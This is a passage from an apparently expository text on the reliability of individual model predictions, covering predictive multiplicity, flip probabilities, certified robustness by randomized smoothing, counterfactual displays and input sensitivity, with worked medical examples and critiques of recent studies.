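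| Patient | Actual outcome | Model A (chosen) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | ill | ill | ill |
| 2 | well | well | well | well |
| 3 | ill | ill | ill | well |
| 4 | well | well | ill | well |
| 5 | ill | well | ill | ill |

Each model is wrong about one of the five patients, so all three belong to the set even with a tolerance of zero. Model B disagrees with A about patients 4 and 5, and model C disagrees with A about patients 3 and 5. Patients 3, 4 and 5 would therefore each get a different prediction from at least one equally accurate model, so the ambiguity is 3/5. But replacing A with either B or C would change only two predictions, so the discrepancy is 2/5.

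When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than they get wrong between them. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed 1/5 + 1/5 = 2/5 here, but ambiguity can. If we add a model D that is wrong only about patient 1 and a model E that is wrong only about patient 2, ambiguity rises to 5/5, although every model is still 80% accurate and discrepancy is still 2/5.

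### Agreement about one patient

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole test set. For a single case, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, propose *adjusted pairwise prediction agreement*. It starts from the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give the case the same prediction. If there are M models and n_c of them predict class c, this probability is

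PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)),

where the sum runs over the classes. It equals one minus the flip rate. For patient 5, two models predict "ill" and one predicts "well", so PPA = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3.

Three models that choose between two classes cannot agree less than that, because at least two of them must coincide. The adjustment therefore rescales the result:

APPA = (PPA − PPA_min) / (1 − PPA_min),

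where PPA_min is the agreement that remains when the models spread as evenly as possible over the classes. Patients 1 and 2 now score 1, and the other three score 0.

Three of the example model's ten refits favoured treatment, which gives a PPA of 0.53, a PPA_min of 0.44 and an APPA of 0.16. APPA always runs from 0 to 1, whereas the flip rate cannot exceed 0.56 for ten refits. APPA also drops quickly. With 50 models and two classes, it falls to 0.92 when one model disagrees with the rest and to 0.64 when five do.

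### Networks that differ only in their last layer

Lockfisch and colleagues applied the measure to abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 50 networks for each combination of these five data sets and four network architectures, or 1,000 in total. The 50 networks in each group started from the same network, which others had trained on everyday photographs, and differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

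Even this small change altered some diagnoses. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

The 50% figure makes the networks seem less consistent than they are. Two randomly drawn networks from that ultrasound group agreed on 89.4% of the images. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differs from the rest. If every network had an independent 1% chance of differing on each image, about 40% of the images would be unstable, and training more networks would raise that share. The average disagreement between pairs does not depend on the number of networks in this way, so it is a better guide to what would happen if a hospital had received a different network.

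It is also doubtful that all the networks were "equally valid". Lockfisch and colleagues treated a network as indistinguishable from the best one in its group if the 95% confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped. Only two networks failed this test. But the ultrasound test set contained just 156 images. In one group, the best network was wrong on 9.6% of them, and another network would have had to be wrong on 21.8% to count as worse. The test could therefore miss a doubling of the error rate, so passing it is weak evidence that networks are equally accurate.

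They also used McNemar's test, which compares two networks on the same images and can detect smaller differences. For one architecture on the abdominal CT scans, only 12.2% of the other networks were then indistinguishable from the best on the test images. Some of the best network's lead will have been luck, because it was the best of 50. Networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, so a developer who picks the one with the highest validation score may not get the best network, but this doesn't mean that all 50 are equally good.

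### Better models and abstaining ensembles

The first remedy Lockfisch and colleagues suggest is a more accurate model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas had argued in 2022 that greater complexity could increase multiplicity by increasing variance. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues trained another 500 networks and compared two versions of one architecture, one with 5.3 million parameters and one with 19.5 million. On the retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 9.9 percentage points. On the ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and the unanimous share by 12.8 points. Stability hardly changed where accuracy stayed about the same.

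These averages do not show that 30.8% of the ultrasound images switched groups with the larger network, either from stable to unstable or the reverse. Upgrading to a larger network can therefore make a patient's diagnosis depend on the random seed when it had been consistent before.

Their second remedy is an ensemble that makes a prediction only if all its members agree and otherwise refers the case to an expert. For one architecture on the CT scans, two single networks agreed on 93.3% of images, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 95.9% of the images for which the first made a prediction. But on the ultrasounds, agreement was lower between ensembles than between single networks for two of the four architectures, in one case 87.9% compared with 90.0%. Lockfisch and colleagues call the ensemble figures conservative because an image cannot count as stable if the second ensemble abstains.

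Models can also all agree and be wrong. In one group of X-ray networks, every network had an error rate of at least 16.4%, but two randomly drawn networks disagreed on only 2.7% of predictions. The networks must therefore have shared most of their errors, and an ensemble of them would make those errors without abstaining.

### When the modelling choices change

Random starting weights are a small part of what a developer could have done differently. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) varied other choices in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A risk of 0.1 or more favours specialised surgery. They used 33 modelling approaches (27 versions of logistic regression and 6 random forests or XGBoost models), 6 ways of measuring the tumour and handling missing blood tests, and training data from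 3 hospitals, for a total of 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models for each size of training set.

All the models used the same six inputs and estimated the risk for the same 100 real patients from Leuven. They were trained on synthetic patients generated to resemble real patients from each hospital. In the table, the range is the width of the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks, and the minority share is the share of models whose predictions for a patient fall on the less common side of the 0.1 threshold. Both are averages over the 100 patients.

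| What varied | Range, 400 training patients | Range, 10,000 | Minority share, 400 | Minority share, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 0.22 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| Modelling approach | 0.22 | 0.18 | 6% | 5% |
| Measurement and missing data (logistic regression) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% | 4% |
| Hospital (logistic regression) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 8% | 8% |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.39 | 12% | 11% |

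With 25 times as many patients, the range due to sampling shrank to about a fifth, as expected from statistical theory. The variation from other sources hardly changed. A developer with 10,000 patients who reported only a bootstrap interval would therefore give a very incomplete picture of how much the prediction could have differed. For the most extreme patient, the range across all models was 0.98, almost the whole scale.

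The rows are based on different numbers of models, so small differences between them mean little. With three hospitals, the minority share for a patient is either zero or one third, so the 8% average for hospitals means that the decision for roughly a quarter of the patients depended on which hospital supplied the training data.

The bottom row does not strictly measure predictive multiplicity, because Barreñada and colleagues did not require the models to be equally accurate. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a patient with cancer receives a higher predicted risk than a patient without it. With 10,000 training patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and using some of the models would have been worse than using none. Statisticians advise against some of the modelling approaches, such as splitting age into "above" and "below" the median.

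The logistic regressions allow a fairer comparison. With 10,000 training patients, the 27 versions had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93, and all were clinically useful by the study's measure. A patient's predictions still had an average range of 0.11, nearly three times the range due to sampling, which is the part a bootstrap would reveal. Excluding the weak models therefore reduces the disagreement but, as in the deep vein thrombosis study, does not eliminate it. All versions used the same six inputs, so the disagreement would probably have been larger if developers had chosen different ones.

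### Estimating disagreement from a few models

Few developers can train hundreds of large models to find out which cases they would disagree about. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, estimate this from a handful of models, or even one. Their reasoning is that another model is unlikely to reverse a prediction that is far from the threshold and barely moves when the input changes slightly. The steps are:

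1. Take M trained models and average their predicted probabilities for the case.
2. Calculate the distance of this average from 0.5. This is the ensemble margin.
3. Make S slightly altered copies of the case. For a language model, this means shifting the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, by a small fixed distance in random directions.
4. Run every model on every copy and average the absolute changes from that model's original prediction. This is the local variability.
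5. Subtract the local variability from the margin.
6. Refer the case to a person if the result is below a chosen threshold.

In symbols, with f_k for the models, f̄ for their average and v_j for the altered copies,

c(x) = |f̄(x) − 0.5| − (1/(MS)) Σ_k Σ_j |f_k(x) − f_k(v_j)|.

Suppose three models give the example patient probabilities of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.49. The average is 0.45, so the margin from the 0.5 threshold is 0.05. If the altered copies change the predictions by 0.02 on average, the score is 0.03, close to the bottom of the useful range. All three models favour "do not treat", so a simple vote would show no disagreement, but a fourth model could easily give a probability above 0.5. For a different decision threshold, such as the 0.1 for ovarian tumours, the margin would have to be measured from that threshold.

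Banerjee and colleagues prove that the score from a small ensemble approaches the score for the whole Rashomon set as M and S grow. Their experiments are more informative than this theorem, because the proof assumes that every model's prediction for the case is within a fixed distance of the average. If that distance is small, the theorem excludes the cases on which the models disagree most, and if it is large, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a small ensemble.

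For these, they fine-tuned a large pool of language models for each task and kept 100 whose error rate was within three percentage points of the best. They then checked how well scores from small ensembles predicted the disagreement between pairs of the 100 models. The table gives rank correlations for the language model BERT on two tasks: recognising whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether a film review is positive. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the disagreement put the cases in the same order.

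| Score | Paraphrases, 1 model | Paraphrases, 5 models | Reviews, 1 model | Reviews, 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin minus local variability | 0.793 | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.753 |
| Margin alone | 0.786 | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| Same score, with the margin averaged over the altered copies | 0.755 | 0.848 | 0.682 | 0.751 |
| Score of Hamman and colleagues, as tested | 0.679 | 0.713 | 0.244 | 0.202 |

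Using five models instead of one helped a good deal, while adding the altered copies helped much less. The margin alone performs worse, as Banerjee and colleagues stress, but for a single model the differences are 0.007 and 0.012. With one model, the margin is the confidence score minus 0.5, so in these two tasks an ordinary confidence score already gave a reasonable idea of which cases other models would classify differently.

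The last row concerns an earlier measure that Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues published in 2025. For each altered copy, it takes one model's predicted probability and subtracts the absolute change in that probability, then averages the results. Banerjee and colleagues always used the probability of the positive class, so a review with a 0.02 probability of being positive scores about 0.01 and looks highly inconsistent, although hardly any other model would call it positive. This error explains much of the poor result for reviews.

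However, as Banerjee and colleagues note, the original measure uses the probability of whichever class the model predicts, so the same review would score about 0.97. For one model and two classes, the original measure equals the score in the third row plus 0.5, provided the altered copies stay on the same side of the threshold on average. A fair test would probably have given it correlations of about 0.76 and 0.68, close to those of the new measure. The original measure's weakness is that it relies on one model. If it is averaged over several models, some may predict different classes, and the average would then mix probabilities of different classes.

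The new measure misses cases that all the models get wrong with confidence, because these have a wide margin. Banerjee and colleagues' results for the paraphrase task imply that an ensemble of ten models referred about 31% of the sentence pairs to a person and let through about a fifth of its errors. A single model referred 21% of the pairs and let through 45% of its errors. The ensemble caught more errors partly because it referred more cases, and 36% of the cases it referred were errors, compared with 40% for the single model.

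### Arbitrary decisions or an arbitrary tolerance

Lockfisch and colleagues argue that a prediction on which equally valid models disagree is arbitrary, because a random seed determined it rather than anything about the patient. They acknowledge an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman that an isolated arbitrary decision is not necessarily wrong. But they think that in medicine, patients have a right to consistent treatment and cannot meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale changes from one valid model to the next.

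One can object that the developer's definition of "equally valid" creates much of the disagreement. Reversing a model's prediction for one patient in a test set of 1,000 changes its error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a tolerance of that size admits the altered model if the original was the best one. If the class of models is flexible enough to allow such changes, we can do the same for each patient in turn, and the ambiguity is 100%. Since this can happen with any data set, we can learn little about a particular patient from the ambiguity.

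This is a good objection to ambiguity, but a weaker one to pairwise agreement among models that somebody has trained. Nobody would train a model to make an exception for one patient, but the networks in the imaging study came from an ordinary training procedure, and any of them could have been used in a hospital. A developer who wants to show that disagreement is real should therefore report how the models were produced, how many there were and how often two of them disagreed, not just whether any of them gave a different prediction.

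A deeper objection is that there may be no correct individual risk for the models to disagree about. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that every person belongs to many groups with different levels of risk, so valid methods that use different risk factors can give very different results for the same person. On this view, neither model has to be mistaken, and choosing between them means choosing a comparison group. But the argument does not cover models that use the same inputs. The networks in the imaging study all received the same scan, so the patient's comparison group stayed the same, and the word "arbitrary" seems fair there because only the starting weights differed.

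Barreñada and colleagues accept that two equally useful models may recommend opposite treatments for the same person, and they don't think this is a reason to reject either model. In their view, using a model is justified if decisions based on it improve patients' outcomes overall and doctors acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment. This is a good reason to use a model rather than none, but a weaker reason to act on one model's recommendation for a patient when an equally useful model is available and contradicts it.

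The contradiction matters more when the probabilities are further apart. With a threshold of 0.5, models that give 0.45 and 0.55 lead to different treatments, but by either model's estimate the treatments are almost equally good, so little is lost by choosing either. If the models give 0.1 and 0.9, the treatment chosen using one model would be a serious mistake by the other's estimate, so a further test or a specialist's opinion is much more useful.

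## How far the input can change before the decision changes

We measure robustness by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the patient's data. This matters to doctors because laboratories make errors, patients misremember, and a marker level can rise between the test and the appointment. If a slightly different value would have led to the opposite decision, it may be worth repeating the test before acting.

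For a single case, researchers measure the smallest change that flips the decision, the probability that realistic errors flip it, or a radius within which they can prove that no change to the input flips it.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

For the example patient, aged 60 with a marker level of 1.0, the sum inside the sigmoid is −0.2, and the decision changes when it reaches 0. One unit of the marker adds 0.8, so a marker rise of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 is enough if age stays the same. One year of age adds 0.05, so four more years alone would also be enough.

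Changing both inputs at once gives a shorter route, but to say how much shorter, we have to decide how many years are equivalent to one unit of the marker. A common solution is to measure each input in standard deviations. Suppose these are 10 years for age and 0.5 for the marker. One standard deviation of age then adds 0.5 to the sum and one of the marker adds 0.4, so the shortest straight-line distance to the decision boundary, where the probability is exactly 0.5, is

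0.2 / √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.31 standard deviations.

The patient would reach the boundary at age 62.4 with a marker level of 1.10. If we had treated one year as equivalent to one unit of the marker, the smallest change needed to reach it would have been an increase of 0.249 in the marker and about six days in age.

In this model, changing the units does not change which patients are closest to the boundary, because it multiplies every patient's distance by the same factor. It can change the order when the boundary bends. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) analyses a simple rule whose boundary has a right-angled corner. For example, a rule of this kind might recommend treatment only if the patient is over 65 and the marker is above 1.5. The table gives the distance to the boundary for four patients, measured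 in three ways.

| Patient (age, marker) | Decision | Straight line, raw units | Straight line, standard deviations | Sum of changes, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (68, 2.5) | treat | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B (85, 1.7) | treat | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C (60, 1.25) | do not treat | 5.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| D (57, 2.0) | do not treat | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

B is the most fragile patient when we measure changes in raw units, but A is the most fragile when we measure them in standard deviations. C would need a change in both inputs and D in only one, so C is closer to the boundary than D in a straight line but further away if we add the changes up. None of these distances is the correct one, so a doctor learns very little from "robustness: 0.4" alone.

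Neural networks have no such simple formula for the distance, so developers have to search for a small change that flips the decision. The search may miss a smaller change, which would make the prediction look more robust than it is.

### The probability that measurement error flips the decision

The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary may not be a realistic error. For the example patient, it includes 2.4 extra years of age, but hospitals rarely get a date of birth wrong by that much. If only the marker is uncertain, and the laboratory's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the decision flips when the error exceeds 0.25, or 1.25 standard deviations. The probability of this is 1 − Φ(1.25) = 0.11, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

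The 11% is the chance that the patient's true level is above 1.25, if the doctor knows nothing else about it. The chance that a second test would reverse the decision is higher, about 19%, because the second test has its own error.

Scher and Trügler propose a method that works for any model:

1. Describe the errors that could realistically affect this case, including any tendency of errors in different inputs to occur together.
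2. Draw many sets of errors from that description and add each set to the inputs.
3. Run the model on every altered copy and count the share of copies with a different decision.

The first step needs expert knowledge, and the errors can differ from one patient to the next. If a better laboratory had measured the same marker with a standard deviation of 0.1, the flip probability would be 0.6% instead of 11%, even though the patient would be the same distance from the boundary.

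The shape of the decision boundary also matters. For example, a rule might recommend treatment only if two blood markers both exceed their limits. One patient is one standard deviation of error above the first limit and far above the second, so the decision flips with a probability of 16%. Another patient is one standard deviation above both limits. The shortest distance to the boundary is the same for both patients, but an error in either marker can flip the second patient's decision, so the probability is 29%.

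Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distance to the nearest flipped case could serve as a general robustness score for individual predictions. Scher and Trügler tested this on iris flower measurements, radar signals and a model that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables. In all three, the distance and the flip probability ranked some cases differently. The airport test is the most realistic because its weather data come with ten alternative estimates for each hour, which show how uncertain the inputs were at the time. Many of the forecasts had a flip probability close to zero and none had one above 50%, neither of which a forecaster could have learned from the distances.

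They recommend the method only for models with few inputs because, they say, nobody can explore a space with many dimensions by random sampling. But *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that the sampling error depends on the number of copies, not the number of inputs. With 10,000 copies, the patient's 11% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points even if the model had a thousand inputs. The harder problem with many inputs is describing realistic errors for all of them. Rare flips are also difficult to find, since 10,000 copies will usually miss a flip that happens once in 100,000 times.

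Han and colleagues also offer a shortcut for calculating the probability that the decision stays the same. For a linear model with two classes and equal, independent errors in all inputs, this probability is Φ(distance/σ), where distance is how far the case is from the decision boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For other models, they use a linear approximation near the case, which works well for small errors but poorly for large ones if the boundary is strongly curved.

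### Deliberate changes and accidental ones

The smallest change that flips the decision is the right measure if somebody may choose the change. An insurance applicant who knows how the insurer's model works can report exactly the values that lead to acceptance, however unlikely those values would be as an honest mistake. Nobody chooses a laboratory error, so its probability matters. Han and colleagues compare two cases, one with 99% of its surroundings on the same side of the decision boundary and the other with 1%. A worst-case test classifies both as "not robust", but an accidental error would almost always flip the second and hardly ever the first.

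The gap between the two measures grows with the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights and d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that flips the decision to have the same effect. This is because most of a random change runs parallel to the decision boundary. With two inputs, √d is 1.4, so the distinction hardly matters. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 390. An attacker can therefore flip an image's classification with a change too small to see, while ordinary camera noise of the same size would not affect it.

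Scher and Trügler describe an insurer who rejects a customer and later has to defend the decision. The insurer could check every prediction in advance and pass the less robust ones to a person. If the customer argues that an input was slightly wrong, the flip probability is relevant. But if customers can choose what they report, the insurer also needs to know the smallest change that would flip the decision.

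### A radius within which nothing can flip the decision

Even if a search finds no change that flips the decision, a better search might find one. A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a given size can flip the decision. Exact methods can determine whether such a change exists, but in 2019 they worked only for networks of moderate size. Other methods are conservative and may fail to certify a prediction that is robust, so a missing certificate does not show that a prediction is fragile.

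Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made certificates practical for large networks. Their method replaces the original model f with a smoothed model g, which predicts the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the case:

1. Add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and repeat this many times.
2. Run f on all the copies and take the most frequent class as g's prediction.
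3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p for the probability that f gives this class to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64.

To see why this works for two classes, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the case. Changing the case by some amount δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and g's prediction survives if f still gives the original class to more than half of the moved cloud. All we know about f is that it gives this class to at least a share p of the original cloud. The worst possible f would put the other class directly in the cloud's path, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For a share p of the original cloud to lie in front of that boundary, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the centre. The share of the moved cloud still in front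 of it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

and this is above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

For a linear model, the certified radius R, which assumes the worst case, equals the shortest distance to a different decision. If we measure the example patient's inputs in standard deviations and add noise with σ = 0.5, f gives "do not treat" to 73.4% of noisy copies, so R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.734) = 0.31. In practice we would have to estimate the 73.4% from a sample. If 734 of 1,000 copies received "do not treat", the 95% lower bound would be about 0.71, which would reduce the certified radius to 0.28.

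The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, not to the original model f. With a linear model this makes no difference, because the two always agree, but a neural network and its smoothed version can give the same patient different predictions. A hospital that wants to rely on the certificate has to use the smoothed model for its decisions, and smoothing can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly with σ = 0.25 but only 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, it classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A radius of 1.0 would allow a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Developers also have to train the original network on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified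 accuracy falls sharply if they train it only on clean ones.

A certificate also assumes that changes of the same size are equally plausible in every direction. This assumption fits changes made by an unknown attacker better than it fits laboratory errors. The example patient's radius of 0.31 applies equally to an impossible error in age and a common error in the marker.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

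Tight bounds typically require 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model for each case. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (*RRISE*, 2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each would take a graphics processor more than 1,500 hours. They train a second network to estimate, from the clean input alone, how often the noisy copies would receive the top class. A calibration step then finds a margin to subtract from the estimate so that it is rarely too high, and the formula for R converts the result into a radius. The certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, with one run of the network instead of up to 10,000. The method saves computation only after about 100,000 cases, because preparing the second network also takes computation.

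In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the model's confidence score exceeds a cutoff. They calibrate the test so that, on average, it accepts a prediction that a small change has flipped for at most 5% of future inputs. The table shows their results on ImageNet for a radius of 0.14.

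| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | for each image | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | average over images | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | average over images | 72.4% | 829 |

The last row has the most certified images only because its guarantee is weaker, so an image can pass the low-compute test but fail under ordinary smoothing.

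For a doctor with one patient, the change in the guarantee matters more than the reduced computation. With ordinary smoothing, a certificate can be false only because of unlucky noise, and using more copies makes that risk as small as we like for every patient. If the 5% limit on false certificates is only an average across patients, a group of unusual patients could still have mostly false certificates. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold for any particular input or subpopulation.

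The error rate among approved cases can also exceed 5%. If the low-compute test approves 56.1% of images and wrongly approves 5% of all images, about 9% of its approvals are wrong. The method of Park and colleagues has the same problem. They state their error rate for cases with a positive radius, but their proof limits it only across all cases. If half the cases had a positive radius, an overall error rate of 5% could mean that 10% of those radii are too large.

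### Average robustness scores

Some software gives only one robustness figure for a whole data set. Hamza's *Stability and Robustness Evaluation for Machine Learning Models* documents TrustworthyMLR, an R package. Its robustness function adds normally distributed noise to every input and measures how much the predictions move. By default, the noise has 5% of each input's standard deviation. The function repeats the test ten times and returns an average score between 0 and 1. Another function plots how the score falls as the noise increases.

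A doctor cannot use this score to judge whether the decision for a particular patient is fragile, because the score averages over all patients and ignores the decision threshold. A change in the prediction from 0.45 to 0.51 counts the same as one from 0.85 to 0.91. The score may also be the same for different models. The manual describes the measure as a normalised mean squared error and gives a function that always returns 5 as an example of perfect robustness. If the normalisation divides by the variance of the predictions, as is usual, the default noise gives every linear model with uncorrelated inputs a score of about 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, regardless of its weights.

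### Counterfactual displays

A doctor may find "0.31 standard deviations" hard to interpret. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case with a different result, for example, "The decision would change if the marker were 1.25." The doctor can compare this directly with the laboratory's known errors or the patient's recent results.

The sentence shown to the user depends on how the developer measured distance. Many programs divide the change in each input by a measure of that input's spread, then add up the results. For the example patient, this gives age 64 with the marker unchanged, because four years is 0.4 standard deviations, while changing only the marker would take 0.25 units, or 0.5 standard deviations. Straight-line distance gives age 62.4 and a marker of 1.10. The display shows a marker of 1.25 only if the developer has ruled out changes in age, which is sensible if the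 doctor is worried about laboratory errors.

The sentence also depends on the trained model. Three of the ten retrained models in the earlier example favoured treatment at the patient's current marker level, so the sentence would be false for them. It also describes the model's calculation, not the effect of a treatment. Lowering the marker with a drug would lower the predicted probability, but it might not lower the patient's actual risk.

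Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tested whether counterfactuals can also explain confidence scores to users. Their counterfactuals change the score but not the predicted class. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a person's income is below $50,000. If this person were a manager instead of a service worker, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would be 30.1%. (They define confidence as the difference between the two classes' probabilities, which would be 0.10 for the example patient.) Some participants saw such examples in a table, and others saw a plot of how the confidence changes with one input.

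The study recruited 180 people online, half for predictions about income and half for predictions about employees leaving a company. In each half, 30 people saw examples, 30 saw plots and 30 had no explanation. Participants answered ten questions in which they chose which of three people the model would be most confident about, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Both examples and plots improved scores and increased participants' stated trust in the model. Scores did not differ significantly between the two displays, and participants trusted the plots more than the examples only in the income task.

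The improvement in understanding is not surprising, since the displays contained confidence scores for similar people and the control group saw none. The increase in trust is less clearly good, because participants never had to decide whether to follow a prediction, and so the experiment could not show whether they trusted the right ones. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to future work.

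The participants' written reasons are more useful to a designer. People who saw examples tended to look for the nearest one instead of a trend. In one question, the model was more confident that an employee would leave if the daily pay was lower. Given the options 200, 201 and 247, one participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example. Plots made trends easier to see, but some people refused to extend a line beyond the range shown. When a category had a number in its name, such as "job level 2", many assumed that confidence rose steadily with the number. A counterfactual display for the example patient should therefore show the marker's full plausible range and where the decision changes.

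A later test suggests that a single counterfactual may not be enough. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. A control group saw only the model's prediction. A second group also saw how important each input was, and a third saw one counterfactual house for which the model would have predicted a price €50,000 lower. The fourth saw ranges of values instead. For the example patient, a display of ranges might read, "The decision would change if the marker were between 1.3 and 1.4 and the age between 60 and 62."

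Only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the control group. However, the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the results do not establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior. The estimated effect of a single counterfactual was three quarters as large as that of ranges (−0.123 compared with −0.164, in standardised units of error) and narrowly missed significance. None of the explanations helped people predict the model's output for a new house.

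In the last part of the experiment, people chose for each house whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than the control group, except when three of the ten facts about the house were missing. Choosing the model was usually sensible, because people's own estimates tended to have larger errors. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so their experiment cannot show whether ranges help people recognise the predictions they should override.

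## Which inputs move the prediction, and how stable explanations are

The distance to the decision boundary sums up the whole case in one number, but a doctor deciding which measurement to repeat needs to know how strongly each input moves the probability. We can calculate this sensitivity for a single case, either as a rate of change or as the effect of changing the input by a set amount.

### Rates and finite changes

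The rate is the derivative of the prediction with respect to one input while the others stay fixed. In a logistic regression it equals p(1 − p) times the input's weight. For the example patient, p(1 − p) is 0.2475, so the probability rises at a rate of 0.198 per unit of the marker (0.2475 × 0.8) and 0.012 per year of age (0.2475 × 0.05).

The two rates can't be compared directly, because one unit of the marker is a much larger difference between patients than one year of age. The marker's rate is sixteen times as large, but multiplying each rate by the input's standard deviation (0.5 units for the marker and 10 years for age) gives 0.099 for the marker and 0.124 for age. Age therefore has the larger effect when we consider typical differences between patients. To decide which measurement to repeat, we should multiply each rate by the likely measurement error instead. A laboratory error of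 0.2 units in the marker moves the probability by about 0.04, while age contributes nothing because the hospital knows the date of birth.

A rate holds only at one point. For the 30-year-old with a marker level of 0.5, the same model gives a rate of 0.078 for the marker. Rates also mislead when the change is large. At 0.198 per unit, three more units of the marker would raise the example patient's predicted probability from 0.45 to 1.04, which is impossible. The model actually gives 0.90.

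We can avoid this extrapolation by running the model twice and subtracting:

f(x with input j raised by h) − f(x).

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) uses such differences without dividing by h, so the result is a change in the prediction. The definition also allows several inputs to change together.

Finite changes are especially useful for decision trees and random forests. Their predictions change in steps, many small ones in a forest, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a tree gives the example patient a probability of 0.40 if the marker is at most 1.2 and 0.70 if it is higher. At the patient's level of 1.0 the derivative is zero, so a doctor might conclude that the marker does not matter, but a rise of 0.25 would add 0.30 to the probability. A rise of 0.1 would change nothing, so the result depends on the size of the change, h. A display should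 therefore state h, and the developer should base it on a realistic error or change.

### The whole curve for one patient

We can also keep age at 60, vary the marker over its whole range instead of choosing one h, and plot the predictions. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced this plot, called an individual conditional expectation curve. For the example patient, the prediction is 0.27 at a marker level of 0, 0.45 at 1, 0.65 at 2 and 0.80 at 3. A tree's curve would show the step at 1.2 that the derivative misses.

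The better-known partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves over many patients, which can hide differences between them. If a higher marker raised the predicted risk for half of the patients and lowered it equally for the other half, the average curve would be flat. *Statistical enhanced learning for modeling and prediction tennis matches* (2025) therefore recommends the individual curves for finding interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

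Parts of a curve may be based on little data. If the marker normally rises with age, the training data may contain no 60-year-olds with a level of 0. The model still returns a probability there, but that probability depends mostly on the assumed form of the model. Marking the range of levels seen in similar patients would warn the doctor which parts of the curve have little data.

### Inputs that act together

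Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in a model's predictions comes from each input. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var(E[f(X) | X_i]) / Var(f(X)).

To calculate the numerator, we fix input i at one value and average the predictions over all the other inputs. We repeat this for every value of input i and take the variance of the averages. The denominator is the variance of all the predictions.

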